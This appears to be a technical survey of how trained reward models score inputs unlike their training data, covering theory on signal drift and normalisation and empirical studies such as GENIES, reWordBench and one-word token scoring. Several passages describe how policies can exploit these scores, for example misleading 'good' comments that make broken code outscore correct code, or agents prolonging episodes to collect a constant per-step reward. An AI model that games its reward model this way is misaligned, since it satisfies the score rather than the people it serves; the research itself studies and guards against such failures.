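Kang and colleagues traced the drift to the way signals pass through a trained network. Each layer multiplies its input representation by a weight matrix, and after training the matrix responds strongly to only a few directions. Representations of training inputs lie largely along those directions, but representations of unfamiliar inputs lie less along them, so the product is smaller and the signal shrinks further at each layer. If an unfamiliar input kept 70% as much signal as a training input at each of four layers, it would have 24% as much at the end. The biases don't depend on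 the input, so they account for more of the output as the signal shrinks.

The researchers measured both effects in networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs. As they rotated the digits further or added more noise, the representations in the later layers shrank, and a smaller share of each lay along the main directions of the next weight matrix. A larger network trained on ImageNet, a big photograph collection, showed the same trends. The researchers also calculated what the smaller networks would output if the signal at a late layer vanished. This output, which depends only on the remaining biases and weights, was close to the optimal constant for both cross-entropy and squared error.

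Their theory covers deep ReLU networks without biases, trained to separate two classes with an exponential loss, on input vectors of length at most 1. In sufficiently deep and wide networks, each weight matrix is close to rank one, so it responds almost entirely to a single direction. The theorem bounds the network's average output on unfamiliar inputs if their representations at some layer lie almost entirely outside that direction. It doesn't prove that unfamiliar inputs have this property. The evidence for that comes from the measurements.

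In a second result, the last layer has a bias, which becomes proportional to the sum of the labels (+1 or −1) of the training examples closest to the decision boundary. This bias approximates the optimal constant only if those examples have about the same mix of labels as the whole training set.

### Exceptions

Predictions do not drift toward the optimal constant on every unfamiliar input. Kang and colleagues altered images of digits with the fast gradient sign method, which moves each pixel slightly in the direction that most increases the classifier's loss. These images had a higher out-of-distribution score than ordinary test images, yet the predictions on them were further from the optimal constant. Their representations were larger at every layer, possibly because the method had aligned them with the network's weights.

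This exception is serious for reward models because training a policy against one is also a search for inputs with unusual outputs, though by trying behaviour rather than following the gradient with respect to pixels. If the search finds behaviour whose representation lies along the learned directions, it doesn't help that other unfamiliar behaviour tends to get a constant score.

Another exception, found without a search, came from a network that estimated people's ages from photographs. Its predictions moved towards the constant when the researchers blurred the faces, but away from it, towards higher ages, when they added impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values. Kang and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. A reward model that had learned to score detailed-looking answers highly might similarly overrate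 dense nonsense.

### When reversion produces caution

A constant prediction can be useful if it leads to a cautious action. Kang and colleagues tested this with a task in which an agent either names the class of an image or abstains. A correct answer scores +1, a wrong answer −4, and abstaining 0. On average, naming a class beats abstaining only if the probability $p$ of being right satisfies $p - 4(1-p) > 0$, or $p > 0.8$.

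One agent used a network with a separate output predicting the reward of each option, and chose the option with the highest prediction. With ten equally common classes, naming a particular class is right a tenth of the time, so its average reward is $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-4) = -3.5$. Abstaining always earns 0, so an agent whose predictions have reverted to these averages abstains.

The other agent was an ordinary classifier trained with cross-entropy to predict the best action. The best action for a training image is always its true class, so abstaining is never a label. The classifier's optimal constant prediction is the share of each class in the training data, and an agent that reverts to it keeps guessing a class instead of abstaining.

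On four image datasets, the reward predictor and the classifier earned similar rewards on familiar images. As the images became less familiar, the reward predictor abstained more often and increasingly outperformed the classifier, which almost never abstained. The reward predictor's results were fairly close to those of a third agent that used the true reward rule and calibrated its confidence on the unfamiliar images.

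The reward predictor's cautious predictions came from its training data and architecture, not from a general tendency of neural networks. The data contained absolute rewards for wrong guesses and for abstaining, and the network had a separate output for each option. Reward models more often take the option as part of the input and return one number. If that number reverts to a single constant, naming a class and abstaining get the same predicted reward, so the agent has no reason to abstain.

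### Size and direction

The straight lines and the drift towards a constant arise when inputs are far from the data in different ways. In the theorems of Xu and colleagues and Hein and colleagues, the input keeps its direction and gets longer. In most of the experiments by Kang and colleagues, the input is an image with a limited range of pixel values, so it can become unfamiliar mainly by changing direction. Hein and colleagues note that this limited range prevents their theorem from applying directly to images.

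For a ReLU network without biases, a single formula covers both cases. Multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies every hidden activation and the output by the same number, so

$$r(x) = |x|\; r\!\left(\frac{x}{|x|}\right).$$

The predicted reward is the input's length multiplied by the network's response to its direction. An input five times as long as a training input, in the same direction, gets five times the reward. If it instead points in a direction to which the network responds a tenth as strongly, it gets half the training input's reward.

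The more dimensions an input has, the more easily it misses the directions a network has learned. Suppose the first layer responds to just one direction. In $d$ dimensions, a random direction typically overlaps with it by about $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.35 for 8 dimensions and 0.016 for 4,096. To get a reward of the same size as a well-aligned input, a random input would therefore need to be about 3 times as long in 8 dimensions and 64 times as long in 4,096. Even in 4,096 dimensions, reversion would end if the input kept growing, because any nonzero response to its direction would eventually produce a large reward.

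Rocha and colleagues also discuss the conflict and conclude that each finding is correct in its own setting. They claim divergence only for regression networks with unbounded outputs and no normalisation. In their explanation, softmax outputs can't diverge, normalisation limits the activations, and little but the bias remains for distant inputs in high dimensions.

Only the last part explains the drift well. Softmax probabilities are bounded, but Hein and colleagues showed that they can still approach certainty instead of the class shares. Kang and colleagues found the drift in networks trained with squared error, whose outputs are unbounded. They also found similar trends in the representations of networks with batch normalisation, layer normalisation and no normalisation.

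For a robot, a reward model may take a modest number of joint positions and speeds as input. A speed can go far beyond anything in the judged clips, so straight-line growth in the predicted reward is a real danger. Drift towards a constant is more plausible for Atari screens, which have many dimensions and bounded pixel values. Text is also high-dimensional, and the vectors that represent its tokens come from a fixed list, so a token's input vector can't be arbitrarily long. The language model's architecture adds a further limit.

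### Normalisation before the reward head

Many language models normalise the final representation before it reaches the output layer. A common method divides the representation by the root mean square of its entries, then multiplies each entry by a learned factor. With 4,096 entries and every factor equal to 1, the result always has a length of $\sqrt{4096} = 64$. If the reward head has a weight vector of length 1 (about what Hong, Lee and colleagues measured) and no bias, every score lies between −64 and 64. The reward therefore can't keep growing linearly, however large the representation is before normalisation.

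The limit is too loose to keep scores near neutral for responses unlike those in the training data. A representation in a random direction gets a score with a magnitude of about 1, but the limit allows such responses to score dozens of times higher. Normalisation fixes the representation's length but not its direction, and a response gets the maximum score if its representation points the same way as the head's weight vector. Further training can also widen the range by lengthening that vector or increasing the learned factors.

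Normalisation also interferes with the drift towards a constant. Kang and colleagues attribute the drift to representations that shrink until the biases dominate, but the final normalisation restores a shrunken representation to its full length. The score can still settle at a constant if the representation before normalisation has the form $u_0 + s(x)$, where $u_0$ is nonzero and the same for every input, and $s(x)$ depends on the input. As $s(x)$ shrinks, the normalised representation approaches the direction of $u_0$, and the score approaches the head's response to that direction.

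The score of an unfamiliar response need not be zero. If the cosine of the angle between the head and $u_0$ is 0.05, the score settles at $64 \times 0.05 = 3.2$, and the reward model predicts that a person would prefer the unfamiliar response to one with a score of zero about 96% of the time. This can happen even if the head starts at zero, because training on comparisons moves the head along differences between normalised representations, and those differences can have a component along $u_0$.

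Kang and colleagues tested normalisation on fairly small image networks, so their results are weak evidence about a reward head on a large language model. The calculation gives the possible range of scores, but finding where unfamiliar responses fall within it requires measurements on trained reward models.

### The constant under a comparison loss

Kang and colleagues did not test a pairwise loss, which has no unique optimal constant. A constant reward $c$ makes every margin zero, so the loss is $\log 2$ per comparison for any $c$. Therefore, even if a reward model reverts to an optimal constant on unfamiliar inputs, that constant need not be zero.

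Cross-entropy has a similar ambiguity, because adding the same number to every class score doesn't change the loss. This is harmless for a classifier, since all of the optimal constants give the same class probabilities. With comparisons, every optimal constant predicts a 50% chance for any two options that receive it as their reward, but the choice of constant matters because a policy also weighs those options against familiar ones. If familiar behaviour scores between −1 and 3, a constant of 5 ranks everything unfamiliar above it, and a constant of −5 does the reverse.

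If the whole network had to be constant, a squared penalty would give $c = 0$, since the penalty is smallest when all the weights are zero. But a trained reward model isn't constant, and its output on inputs whose signal has vanished depends on biases and weights that training has adjusted for other reasons.

The output bias is the simplest of these. Training with squared error moves it towards the average label, which helps explain why the networks in the experiments returned to the right constant. Under a comparison loss, as in the earlier case of all-zero weights, the bias gets no gradient when clips have the same length or each response gets one score, so it stays at zero if it starts there.

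Hidden-layer biases don't have this protection. In the network with one hidden layer, a hidden bias $b_j$ affects the margin $m$ by

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial b_j} = a_j\big[\mathbb{1}_j(x_+) - \mathbb{1}_j(x_-)\big],$$

where $a_j$ is the unit's output weight and $\mathbb{1}_j$ is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it isn't. If the unit is active for both options or for neither, this is zero. If it is active for only one of them, the comparison changes the bias, and with it the reward of an input that sends no signal to the hidden layer.

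A network with one hidden unit shows the effect. Its reward is $r(x) = a\,\mathrm{relu}(wx + b) + c$, where $c$ is now the output bias. Initially, $c$ is zero and $a$, $w$ and $b$ have the same small positive value, so the reward is close to zero over the range of the data. A person prefers the option at 2 to the option at −2. With a squared penalty of $\lambda = 0.1$ on all four parameters, training converges to $a \approx 1.17$, $w \approx 1.05$, $b \approx 0.52$ and $c = 0$.

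| Input | Reward after training |
|---|---|
| 2 (preferred) | 3.06 |
| −2 (rejected) | 0.00 |
| 0 (no signal reaches the hidden unit) | 0.61 |

The last input gets 0.61, which differs from both the starting value and the compared options' average of 1.53. If the person had preferred the option at −2 and $a$ had started slightly below zero, the same input would have got −0.61. A deep network has many hidden biases, and their contributions may partly cancel, but a comparison loss has no term that makes them add up to zero.

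Comparisons between clips of different lengths do determine a best constant reward per step, but that constant isn't neutral. Suppose one clip is always 10 steps longer than the other, and people choose the longer one 75% of the time. The best constant $c$ then satisfies $\sigma(10c) = 0.75$, so $c = (\ln 3)/10$, or about 0.11. If the reward model's predictions reverted to this value on unfamiliar steps, an agent would earn about 0.11 for each one and could gain by prolonging the episode.

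In the abstention task, reversion could still be useful if the network were trained on comparisons. Suppose it keeps one output per option and people compare the options for each image, preferring the correct class to abstaining and abstaining to a wrong class. With ten equally common classes, each class beats abstaining for 10% of the images, so the best constant outputs put abstaining above every class by $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. An agent would therefore abstain if its network's outputs reverted to these constants. Adding the same number to every output wouldn't change that choice.

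If the network produces a single output for each image and option together, complete reversion to a constant would again give every option the same score. The agent would abstain only if the network still scored the options differently once its output no longer depended on the image. Rocha and colleagues warn that people may be less suspicious of a plausible constant than of a prediction that visibly diverges. The constant would be particularly hard to notice in a reward model, because it could fall anywhere within the range of scores for familiar behaviour.

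## What trained reward models predict on unfamiliar inputs

A reward model can rank unfamiliar responses correctly and still give all of them scores far from neutral. Suppose ordinary answers to a prompt score between −2 and 2, but two answers in a language missing from the comparisons score 9 and 8, with the better answer scoring higher. A ranking test would count this pair as a success, even though both answers outscore everything a person approved. Two answers with almost neutral scores of 0.1 and 0.2 would count as a failure if they were in the wrong order. Most studies of trained reward models report only how often the ranking is right.

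Accuracy still gives some clues about scores. The theory and the experiments on other networks suggest four ways a score might behave on an input that no comparison covers, and each would produce different test results.

| Behaviour of the score | Accuracy on unfamiliar pairs | Margins | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at a zero start | 50%, because every pair ties | Zero | Zero |
| Returns to a shared constant | Falls to 50% once the scores tie | Shrink towards zero | Alike, at any level |
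| Grows along a learned feature | Above 50% if the feature goes with quality, below if it doesn't | Can be large | Spread out, perhaps beyond the familiar range |
| Follows pretrained associations | Depends on how good the associations are | Can be large | Differ between backbones, even with the same comparisons |

If a reward model ranks unfamiliar pairs wrongly much more than half the time, it isn't scoring both responses equally, because ties would give 50% accuracy. In the tests so far, scores clearly follow learned features and pretrained associations. There is one weak sign that they fall back to a shared constant, and almost no evidence about whether they fall back to their starting values.

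### Training on one dataset and testing on another

The mildest shift is from one preference dataset to another. Pukdee and colleagues trained linear reward models on Llama embeddings using four preference datasets, and tested them all on the same comparisons from one of the four, UltraFeedback, which covers general instructions. Of the other three, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF focus on safety, and SHP comes from votes on Reddit. The figures are averages over five random seeds.

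| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

Training on a different dataset lowered accuracy by 4 to 8 points. Pukdee and colleagues argue that a reward model needs both large margins and good connectivity to the test data. The two safety datasets have large margins but low connectivity, SHP has high connectivity but small margins, and UltraFeedback does well on both. This explanation is plausible, but four datasets are too few to establish it, and HH-RLHF did slightly worse than PKU-SafeRLHF despite having nearly four times the connectivity and a slightly larger margin.

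The correct answers in this test came from another reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which relabelled the UltraFeedback comparisons. Judging by its name, it probably uses a backbone from the same family as the models tested, so some of the agreement may come from shared pretraining rather than from the training comparisons. The results also cover only the order of the scores, not their level.

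Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, tested much larger shifts. They built 69 pairs of datasets, and for each pair they fine-tuned LLaMA-30B as a reward model on the first dataset, using low-rank adapters, and tested it on the second. Some results look impressive. For example, a reward model trained only on Python problems picked the better answer to US history questions 84% of the time.

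In ordinary training data, the response that follows the instruction also tends to be the one that sounds helpful and true. For other shifts, Clymer and colleagues trained on data of this kind, a mixture of general instructions and exam questions, then tested on prompts where these qualities no longer went together. The reward model scored blatantly disobedient responses higher when a prompt offered $100 for disobeying the instruction, and accurate answers higher when an instruction explicitly asked for a wrong one. It also gave high scores to common human misconceptions. Clymer and colleagues conclude that reward models favour personas that resemble internet text, rather than responses that follow instructions.

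They collected the 15 hardest shifts into a benchmark and measured calibration, which compares a model's predicted probabilities with how often it is right. The typical gap between the two was 0.37 for the fine-tuned reward models. If the margins had shrunk to zero, the models would have predicted 50% for every pair, and the gap could be that large only if they were nearly always right or nearly always wrong. The margins on many unfamiliar pairs must therefore have stayed large.

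### Reworded and reformatted inputs

Far smaller changes can also alter which response a reward model ranks higher. *reWordBench* applies 28 transformations to comparisons from RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models. Each transformation preserves the meaning of the text, or at least which response is better. The study tests seven reward models that output a score, with 3 to 27 billion parameters, three language models that name the better response, and GPT-4o. The table shows the lowest and highest accuracy among the seven scoring models.

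| Transformation | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase the prompt and both responses | 75–91% | 65–80% |
| Replace letters with lookalikes from other alphabets | 75–90% | 51–63% |
| Add the comment "bad" to every line of both programs | 70–96% | 60–94% |
| Add "bad" to the correct program and "good" to the wrong one | 70–96% | 10–56% |
| Append the other program's code, which never runs | 70–96% | 13–50% |
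| Swap the answer formats of right and wrong maths solutions | 55–98% | 53–95% |

When letters were replaced with lookalikes, accuracy fell close to chance, although a person would see no difference on the screen. We can't tell from accuracy alone whether the scores were nearly tied or scattered at random over a wide range.

The misleading comments are more informative. Accuracy fell below 40% for six of the seven models, so the wrong program usually outscored the correct one. A neutral score or a shared constant would not produce this result. The word "good" evidently raised scores, or "bad" lowered them, by more than the difference in score between working and broken code. When both programs carried the comment "bad", accuracy changed by less than 10 points for five of the models. But a ranking test would miss even a very large fall in both scores if they fell equally, because the difference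 between them would stay the same.

Some failures are specific to one model. Shifting each letter of the prompt two places along the alphabet cut one 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 92% to 19%, while the other six models ended up between 59% and 66%. The model that was most accurate on the original test lost its lead under 18 of the 28 transformations.

*reWordBench* also examines the scores themselves, scaled to between 0 and 1 with the logistic function. Some transformations that hardly affected accuracy still changed the scores drastically. In the maths problems from RewardBench, the correct solution always puts its answer in a box and the wrong one always puts it under a heading. Swapping the two formats should change nothing of substance, but it lowered the rewards for correct solutions considerably and raised those for wrong ones somewhat. The reward models had apparently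 learned to score the format, and they continued to do so when it no longer matched correctness.

The squeezing makes it hard to judge how large these changes were relative to a typical margin. A fall from 2 to −2 appears as a fall from 0.88 to 0.12, while an equally large fall from 8 to 4 appears as a fall from 0.9997 to 0.98.

The researchers then trained their own reward model on rated conversations, with the penalty on score differences between paraphrases. On the easier chat examples, a standard model fell from 93.6% to 78.3% under the transformations, and the penalised model fell from 90.5% to 82.6%. The penalty roughly halved the drop, but the penalised model did about three points worse on the original examples.

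### Translated and scrambled summaries

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, asked whether unfamiliar prompts or unfamiliar responses harm a reward model's performance more. They tested a single reward model from the OpenAssistant project, built on the language model DeBERTa, using Reddit posts and summaries from Stiennon and colleagues that resemble its training data. To make the inputs unfamiliar, they machine-translated the posts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish or German.

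| Posts | Summaries | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the summaries hurt the model more than translating the posts. The calibration error is the average gap between accuracy and confidence, where confidence is the model's probability that the higher-scoring summary is the better one. Confidence depends only on the size of the margin between the two scores, so accuracy and calibration error together give a rough estimate of the margins. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was its accuracy plus the calibration error, or about 87% when everything was in English and 86% when only the summaries were translated. Those correspond to margins of about 1.9 and 1.8, so translating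 the summaries hardly reduced the margins even though it made the model less accurate.

LeVine and colleagues also scrambled the text by inserting, deleting or replacing words at random. When they scrambled the summaries lightly, the model's accuracy fell faster than its confidence. With heavier scrambling, its confidence also fell rapidly, until the model was better calibrated than on intact summaries. Scrambling the posts had much less effect, even when only random words remained, so the model seems to have scored the summaries largely without using the posts.

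The loss of confidence means that two heavily scrambled summaries got nearly the same score, as they would if scores were returning to a constant. This is the closest that a reward model in these studies comes to the drift that Kang and colleagues found in image classifiers. A simpler explanation is that the two summaries lose whatever made them different as random words replace the original text, so almost any function of the text would score them alike. Evidence of a shared constant would have to come from different kinds of unfamiliar text. The simpler explanation would not account for random words, French prose and computer code all getting about the same score.

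A further experiment used the level of the scores as well as the margins. To detect unfamiliar inputs, LeVine and colleagues computed

$$S = -\log\left(e^{r_0} + e^{r_1}\right),$$

where $r_0$ and $r_1$ are the rewards of the two summaries. $S$ rises as the rewards fall. When only the summaries were translated, $S$ separated the translated pairs from the English ones with a success rate of 73%. This is the probability that a randomly chosen translated pair has a higher $S$ than a randomly chosen English pair, so 50% would mean no difference. The rate was 63% when only the posts were translated and 77% when both were.

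$S$ also rises when the margin between the two rewards shrinks and their average stays the same. Rewards of 1.5 and −1.5 give −1.55, while two rewards of zero give −0.69. But translation hardly reduced the margins, so the likelier explanation is that the translated summaries scored lower. This one model therefore probably scored foreign-language responses lower than familiar ones, though we can't tell from the success rate how much lower. Low scores may even be fair, since a French summary is of little use to an English reader. That reason doesn't apply when the post was also in French, but the comparison is less reliable in that case because training leaves a free constant for each prompt.

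### Scores for every one-word answer

Most tests use a few thousand selected responses. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) instead scored every possible single-token response to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They did this with ten open reward models of 2 to 27 billion parameters. Models built on Google's Gemma have a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, and those built on Llama 3 have about 128,000. These tokens include whole words, word fragments, bits of code, emoji and blank space.

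Very few of these answers can have appeared in the comparisons. Skywork v0.2, a public preference dataset, has about 77,000 comparisons, so it contains at most 154,000 different responses, and most of those are surely longer than a word. Nearly all the scores are therefore predictions for unsupported inputs.

In the smallest model, which has 2 billion parameters and is built on Gemma, these predictions range from about +4.6 for "LOVE" down to about −9.6. All the answers respond to the same prompt, so the free constant cancels and the differences between scores are meaningful. The gap of about 14 points means the model predicts that people would prefer "LOVE" to the lowest-scoring answer more than 99.999% of the time, though probably nobody has compared the two.

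The highest scores in this model went to meaningful words such as "wonder", "hope" and "bliss", and the lowest to words such as "murderers" and "ransomware". Words with a strong meaning, at least, had moved far from any common value. A list of extremes doesn't show where the meaningless fragments fell, and those tokens would be the most likely to share a constant score.

Christian and colleagues compared reward models' scores for one-word answers with rankings from EloEverything, a website where volunteers choose between people, things and ideas, and found that the two broadly agreed. Forcing every one-word answer's score to zero would have discarded this information.

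Other scores are hard to defend. "Pathologist" scored −9.25, almost the same as "killers". The reward models systematically gave low scores to references to several groups of people, including "homosexuals", "Black people" and "Jews". Christian and colleagues suggest that harmlessness training may be responsible. If annotators reject hateful text about a group, the comparison can lower the score of every feature in that text, including the group's name. The linear model made the same kind of mistake with cited sources.

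The ten models also disagreed considerably with one another, even when they came from the same developer. Part of the disagreement comes from the language models they were built on.

### Values from the base model

One developer trained two of the reward models in that search on the same preference data, using Gemma as the backbone for one and Llama for the other. On the question about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama model to variants of "Freedom". Across all ten models, the choice of backbone accounted for about 27% of the variance in how differently they ranked the tokens.

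In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined this difference using 263 words that psychologists had sorted into two kinds. Agency words concern individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", and communion words concern relationships, such as "friends" and "love". They gave the ten reward models 54 versions of the prompt, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. For the best thing, the Llama models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. For the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The differences were medium-sized by the usual standard (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43).

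The differences between Gemma and Llama models also appeared among the highest-scoring tokens, where the scores matter most for a policy. On average, a Gemma model's top ten tokens included five communion words and no agency words, while a Llama model's included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

The researchers then looked for the same pattern in models before any reward training. They calculated the probabilities that a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model gave to 82 of the nouns as answers. The same difference appeared in both the instruction-tuned and the purely pretrained versions. They also trained their own reward models on both backbones, using the same comparisons and settings for each, and repeated this with different sources and amounts of data. The difference appeared every time, and they called it "surprisingly durable".

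These results mostly concern ranks, so they don't show how far the words were from neutral. But they do show that two reward models trained on the same comparisons with the same settings can disagree systematically about inputs whose scores the comparisons don't determine, partly because their backbones differ.

A reward model replaces the backbone's word-predicting layer with a new head, so it may seem odd that the backbone can pass on its values. Clymer and colleagues noted this puzzle in 2023. They compared their reward model with a rule that needs no reward training and picks the response with the lower perplexity, meaning the one the language model predicts better. The reward model agreed with this rule on 70% of the test examples, but with the correct answers on only 66%. If the two had made their mistakes independently across all the examples, they could have agreed at most 66% of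 the time. Larger models shared even more of the rule's mistakes.

The reward head started from random weights, so it had no built-in bias toward predictable text. Clymer and colleagues point out that reversing all the labels would reverse the results. They considered whether the models had learned to favor low perplexity as a shortcut, since the preferred responses in the training data were usually more predictable. If so, the models should have followed this shortcut more closely when it worked better on the training data, but the correlation was only 0.2. They suggest instead that features common in pretraining text are more salient to the model, so fine-tuning picks them up more readily, but they call their evidence for this weak.

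The kernel formula may explain both observations. The labels determine the sign of each change in score because they mark which response is preferred, while the backbone's representations determine the size of the change and which unseen responses it also affects. Suppose that the preferred responses in the comparisons are warm and constructive. If "love" lies further along the resulting direction in Gemma's representations and "freedom" lies further along it in Llama's, training on the same comparisons will give the two reward models different top-scoring words.

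If a reward model's features come from its pretrained backbone and the comparisons set their weights, it is hard to separate the growth of predicted reward along a learned feature from the influence of pretraining. The best way to tell them apart is to train several backbones on the same comparisons. A mistake that appears with every backbone probably comes from the comparisons, and one that appears in only one family of backbones probably comes from pretraining.

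### Implicit rewards for junk tokens

In the 2026 study, Christian and colleagues also treated the difference between the two language models as a reward model. They started with the implicit reward behind direct preference optimisation, here the logarithm of the ratio of a token's probability under Llama to its probability under Gemma. The raw ratio was unusable because "junk" tokens that neither model would ever produce got some of the largest values.

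If one model gives a token a probability of one in a billion and the other gives it one in a million, the log-ratio is 6.9, although neither model would write the token in practice. To suppress such cases, the researchers multiplied the log-ratio by the token's average probability under the two models, which reduces the score in this example to about 0.0000035. With this weighting, "Freedom" had the highest score in the direction of Llama, and "Love" had the second lowest, above only a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models they tried.

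The need for the weighting suggests a possible problem with implicit rewards in general. Gemma and Llama are separate models, whereas preference optimisation compares a model with its own starting point, so the ratios after preference training should normally be much smaller. But a small absolute change in a tiny probability can produce a large log-ratio. The implicit reward is exactly zero for every text before training. During training, it could change most on text that neither the trained model nor its starting point would write, which is also the text least likely to appear in a comparison.

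### How far scores grow and where they start

The tests with misleading comments and swapped formats show that features still affect scores on unsupported inputs. They don't show whether scores keep rising as a feature gets stronger, as they did along straight lines in the small networks of Xu and colleagues, because none of the tests increased a feature step by step, for instance by adding one "good" comment, then ten, then a hundred. In a language model with a normalised final representation, the score is bounded, but it could exceed the score of the best familiar response long before it reaches that bound.

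Apart from the blank tokens in the one-word search, these studies also give no raw scores for an empty response or for a fluent answer to a different question. An off-topic answer would be a particularly useful test, because the text is familiar and only its relation to the prompt is new. The reward model that LeVine and colleagues tested was little affected by scrambled posts, so it might well score a good summary of the wrong post almost as highly as a good summary of the right one.

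Evidence on starting values is even scarcer. Checking whether a score has stayed where it started requires the same model's score for the same input before and after training, and nearly all published figures come from finished models. The remark by Clymer and colleagues about reversed labels implies that the random start contributes little to their rankings, since a large leftover from the start would keep its sign when the labels changed. However, they don't report a run with reversed labels to test this. For reward models that start at exactly zero, the one-word scores make it doubtful that meaningful answers would stay at zero if they were never compared. The backbones already represent "love" and "murderers" very differently, so the first comparison that involves this difference changes both scores.

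## What a policy does with a neutral prediction

Even if a designer managed to hold every unsupported prediction at zero, the policy would still weigh those zeros against the scores of the options people had compared. Its behaviour would therefore depend on where those scores fell relative to zero.

### Zero beside good and bad alternatives

A policy that always takes the highest-scoring action will take an unseen action with a predicted score of zero if every compared action scores below zero, but not if any compared action scores above zero.

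Language models usually learn under a penalty for moving away from their starting policy $\pi_0$, which makes the same effect gradual. The ideal policy under this penalty is

$$\pi(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Take $\beta = 0.5$ and a model that starts out equally likely to give either of two responses, one compared and one unseen with a score of zero. If the compared response scores +1, training lowers the unseen response's probability from 50% to 12%. If the compared response scores −1, training raises it to 88%.

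This is useful when the known options really are bad. If a robot has dropped the tray with every grip that people have judged, it should try another one. But an option can score below zero without being bad, as the worse of two excellent answers did in a reward table.

A neutral prediction is more worrying when the known options are mildly bad and the unseen one is dangerous. Suppose people have judged a robot scraping a wall (−0.2) and dawdling (−0.3), but nobody has judged it rolling down the stairs. If the reward model predicts a neutral 0 for the stairs, the robot will roll down them because 0 is higher than either known score.

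Zero is the correct score in the theoretical model of Aouad and colleagues, where each response's true reward is an independent draw from one normal distribution and people choose which pairs to compare without knowing anything about the rewards. Whatever the comparisons show, the expected reward of an uncompared response is the overall mean, so choosing it gains or loses nothing on average. Physical hazards don't fit this model well. If nine in ten unseen moves are worth +0.5 and the tenth is worth −20, the average is −1.55, and a score of zero is far too high.

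### The lava example

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a designer who writes a reward for a robot that must reach a target. She expects only dirt and grass on the way. In one version of the experiment, her reward is +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. But the test maps also contain lava, on about 5% of the cells. If the robot gave lava a neutral zero, it would cross lava to avoid grass.

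Their method treats the designer's reward as evidence about what she wants, not as the definition of it. The reward for a path is $w\cdot\phi$, where $\phi$ counts the terrain along the path and $w$ holds a weight for each kind of terrain. A candidate $w$ is likely to the extent that the designer's reward produces behaviour on the training map that is good by the standard of $w$. No path on that map crosses lava, so the lava weight always multiplies zero. The designer's reward therefore can't favour one lava weight over another, and it leaves the robot's belief about lava unchanged, just as comparison data leave a statistician's belief about a table entry unchanged if that entry was never compared.

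Averaging over this belief would bring back the neutral score. If the plausible lava weights are −2, 0 and +2, their mean is zero. The robot instead samples a set of weights from its belief and picks the path $\xi$ with the best worst case:

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\ \min_{i}\ w_i\cdot\phi(\xi).$$

Lava now counts as −2, so the robot crosses the grass. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that taking the minimum separately at every step was much more robust, because no single sampled $w$ then has to contain the worst case for every terrain.

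When the robot had a separate indicator for each terrain, it avoided lava reliably. It also did well with 50-dimensional raw observations and no lava indicator. It did worse when a classifier first sorted each cell into dirt, grass or target. In that case, the method had to find a linear reward on the raw observations that matched behaviour planned on the sorted terrain, which is harder because the sorting isn't linear.

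Even this cautious robot needs a zero point for each reward function, because its choice can depend on where zero is set. Suppose two reward functions are equally plausible. The first gives action A 10 and action B 1, and the second gives A 2 and B 3. A's worst case is 2 and B's is 1, so the robot picks A. If rewards are instead measured relative to B, which subtracts 1 under the first function and 3 under the second, A scores 9 or −1 and B scores 0 under both. A's worst case is now −1, so the robot picks B. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points and got the best results by setting the reward for the average training terrain to zero, although they expect the best choice to vary with the situation.

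Worst-case planning has an obvious cost, which they acknowledge: a robot that avoids unknown lava also avoids an unknown pot of gold.

### Episodes of different lengths

Verma and Kambhampati initialized their reward model to predict 0.4 for every state. This constant doesn't affect how paths of equal length compare, but it matters a lot if the agent can affect when the episode ends. At +0.4 a step, 100 steps total 40 and 10 steps total 4, so the agent gains by prolonging the episode. At zero, the totals are equal. At −0.4, they are −40 and −4, so the agent gains by ending the episode early.

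Zero is special here because the agent gets no reward after the episode ends, so stopping is in effect an option with a fixed score of zero. Comparisons of equal-length clips don't show whether the learned rewards are above or below zero. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proves that even infinitely many comparisons may fail to identify a reward function with the right optimal policies if people judge clips by their summed reward and paths of different lengths are possible from the same state.

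A constant reward can steer an agent. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) showed this in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, using agents whose reward comes from a discriminator, a network that estimates the probability $D$ that a step came from an expert. One common reward, $\log D$, is always negative. When they fixed $D$ at 0.5, every step earned about −0.69 whatever the agent did. Agents in the simpler grid worlds still learned to complete the task, because reaching the goal was the only way to end the episode and stop the negative rewards. In grids where touching lava or opening the wrong door also ended the episode, agents trained on negative rewards learned worse policies.

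Jena and colleagues recommend the reward $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which can be positive or negative and equals zero when the discriminator gives both classes equal probability. It did better than rewards that are always positive or always negative, though the results come from five small environments with three seeds each.

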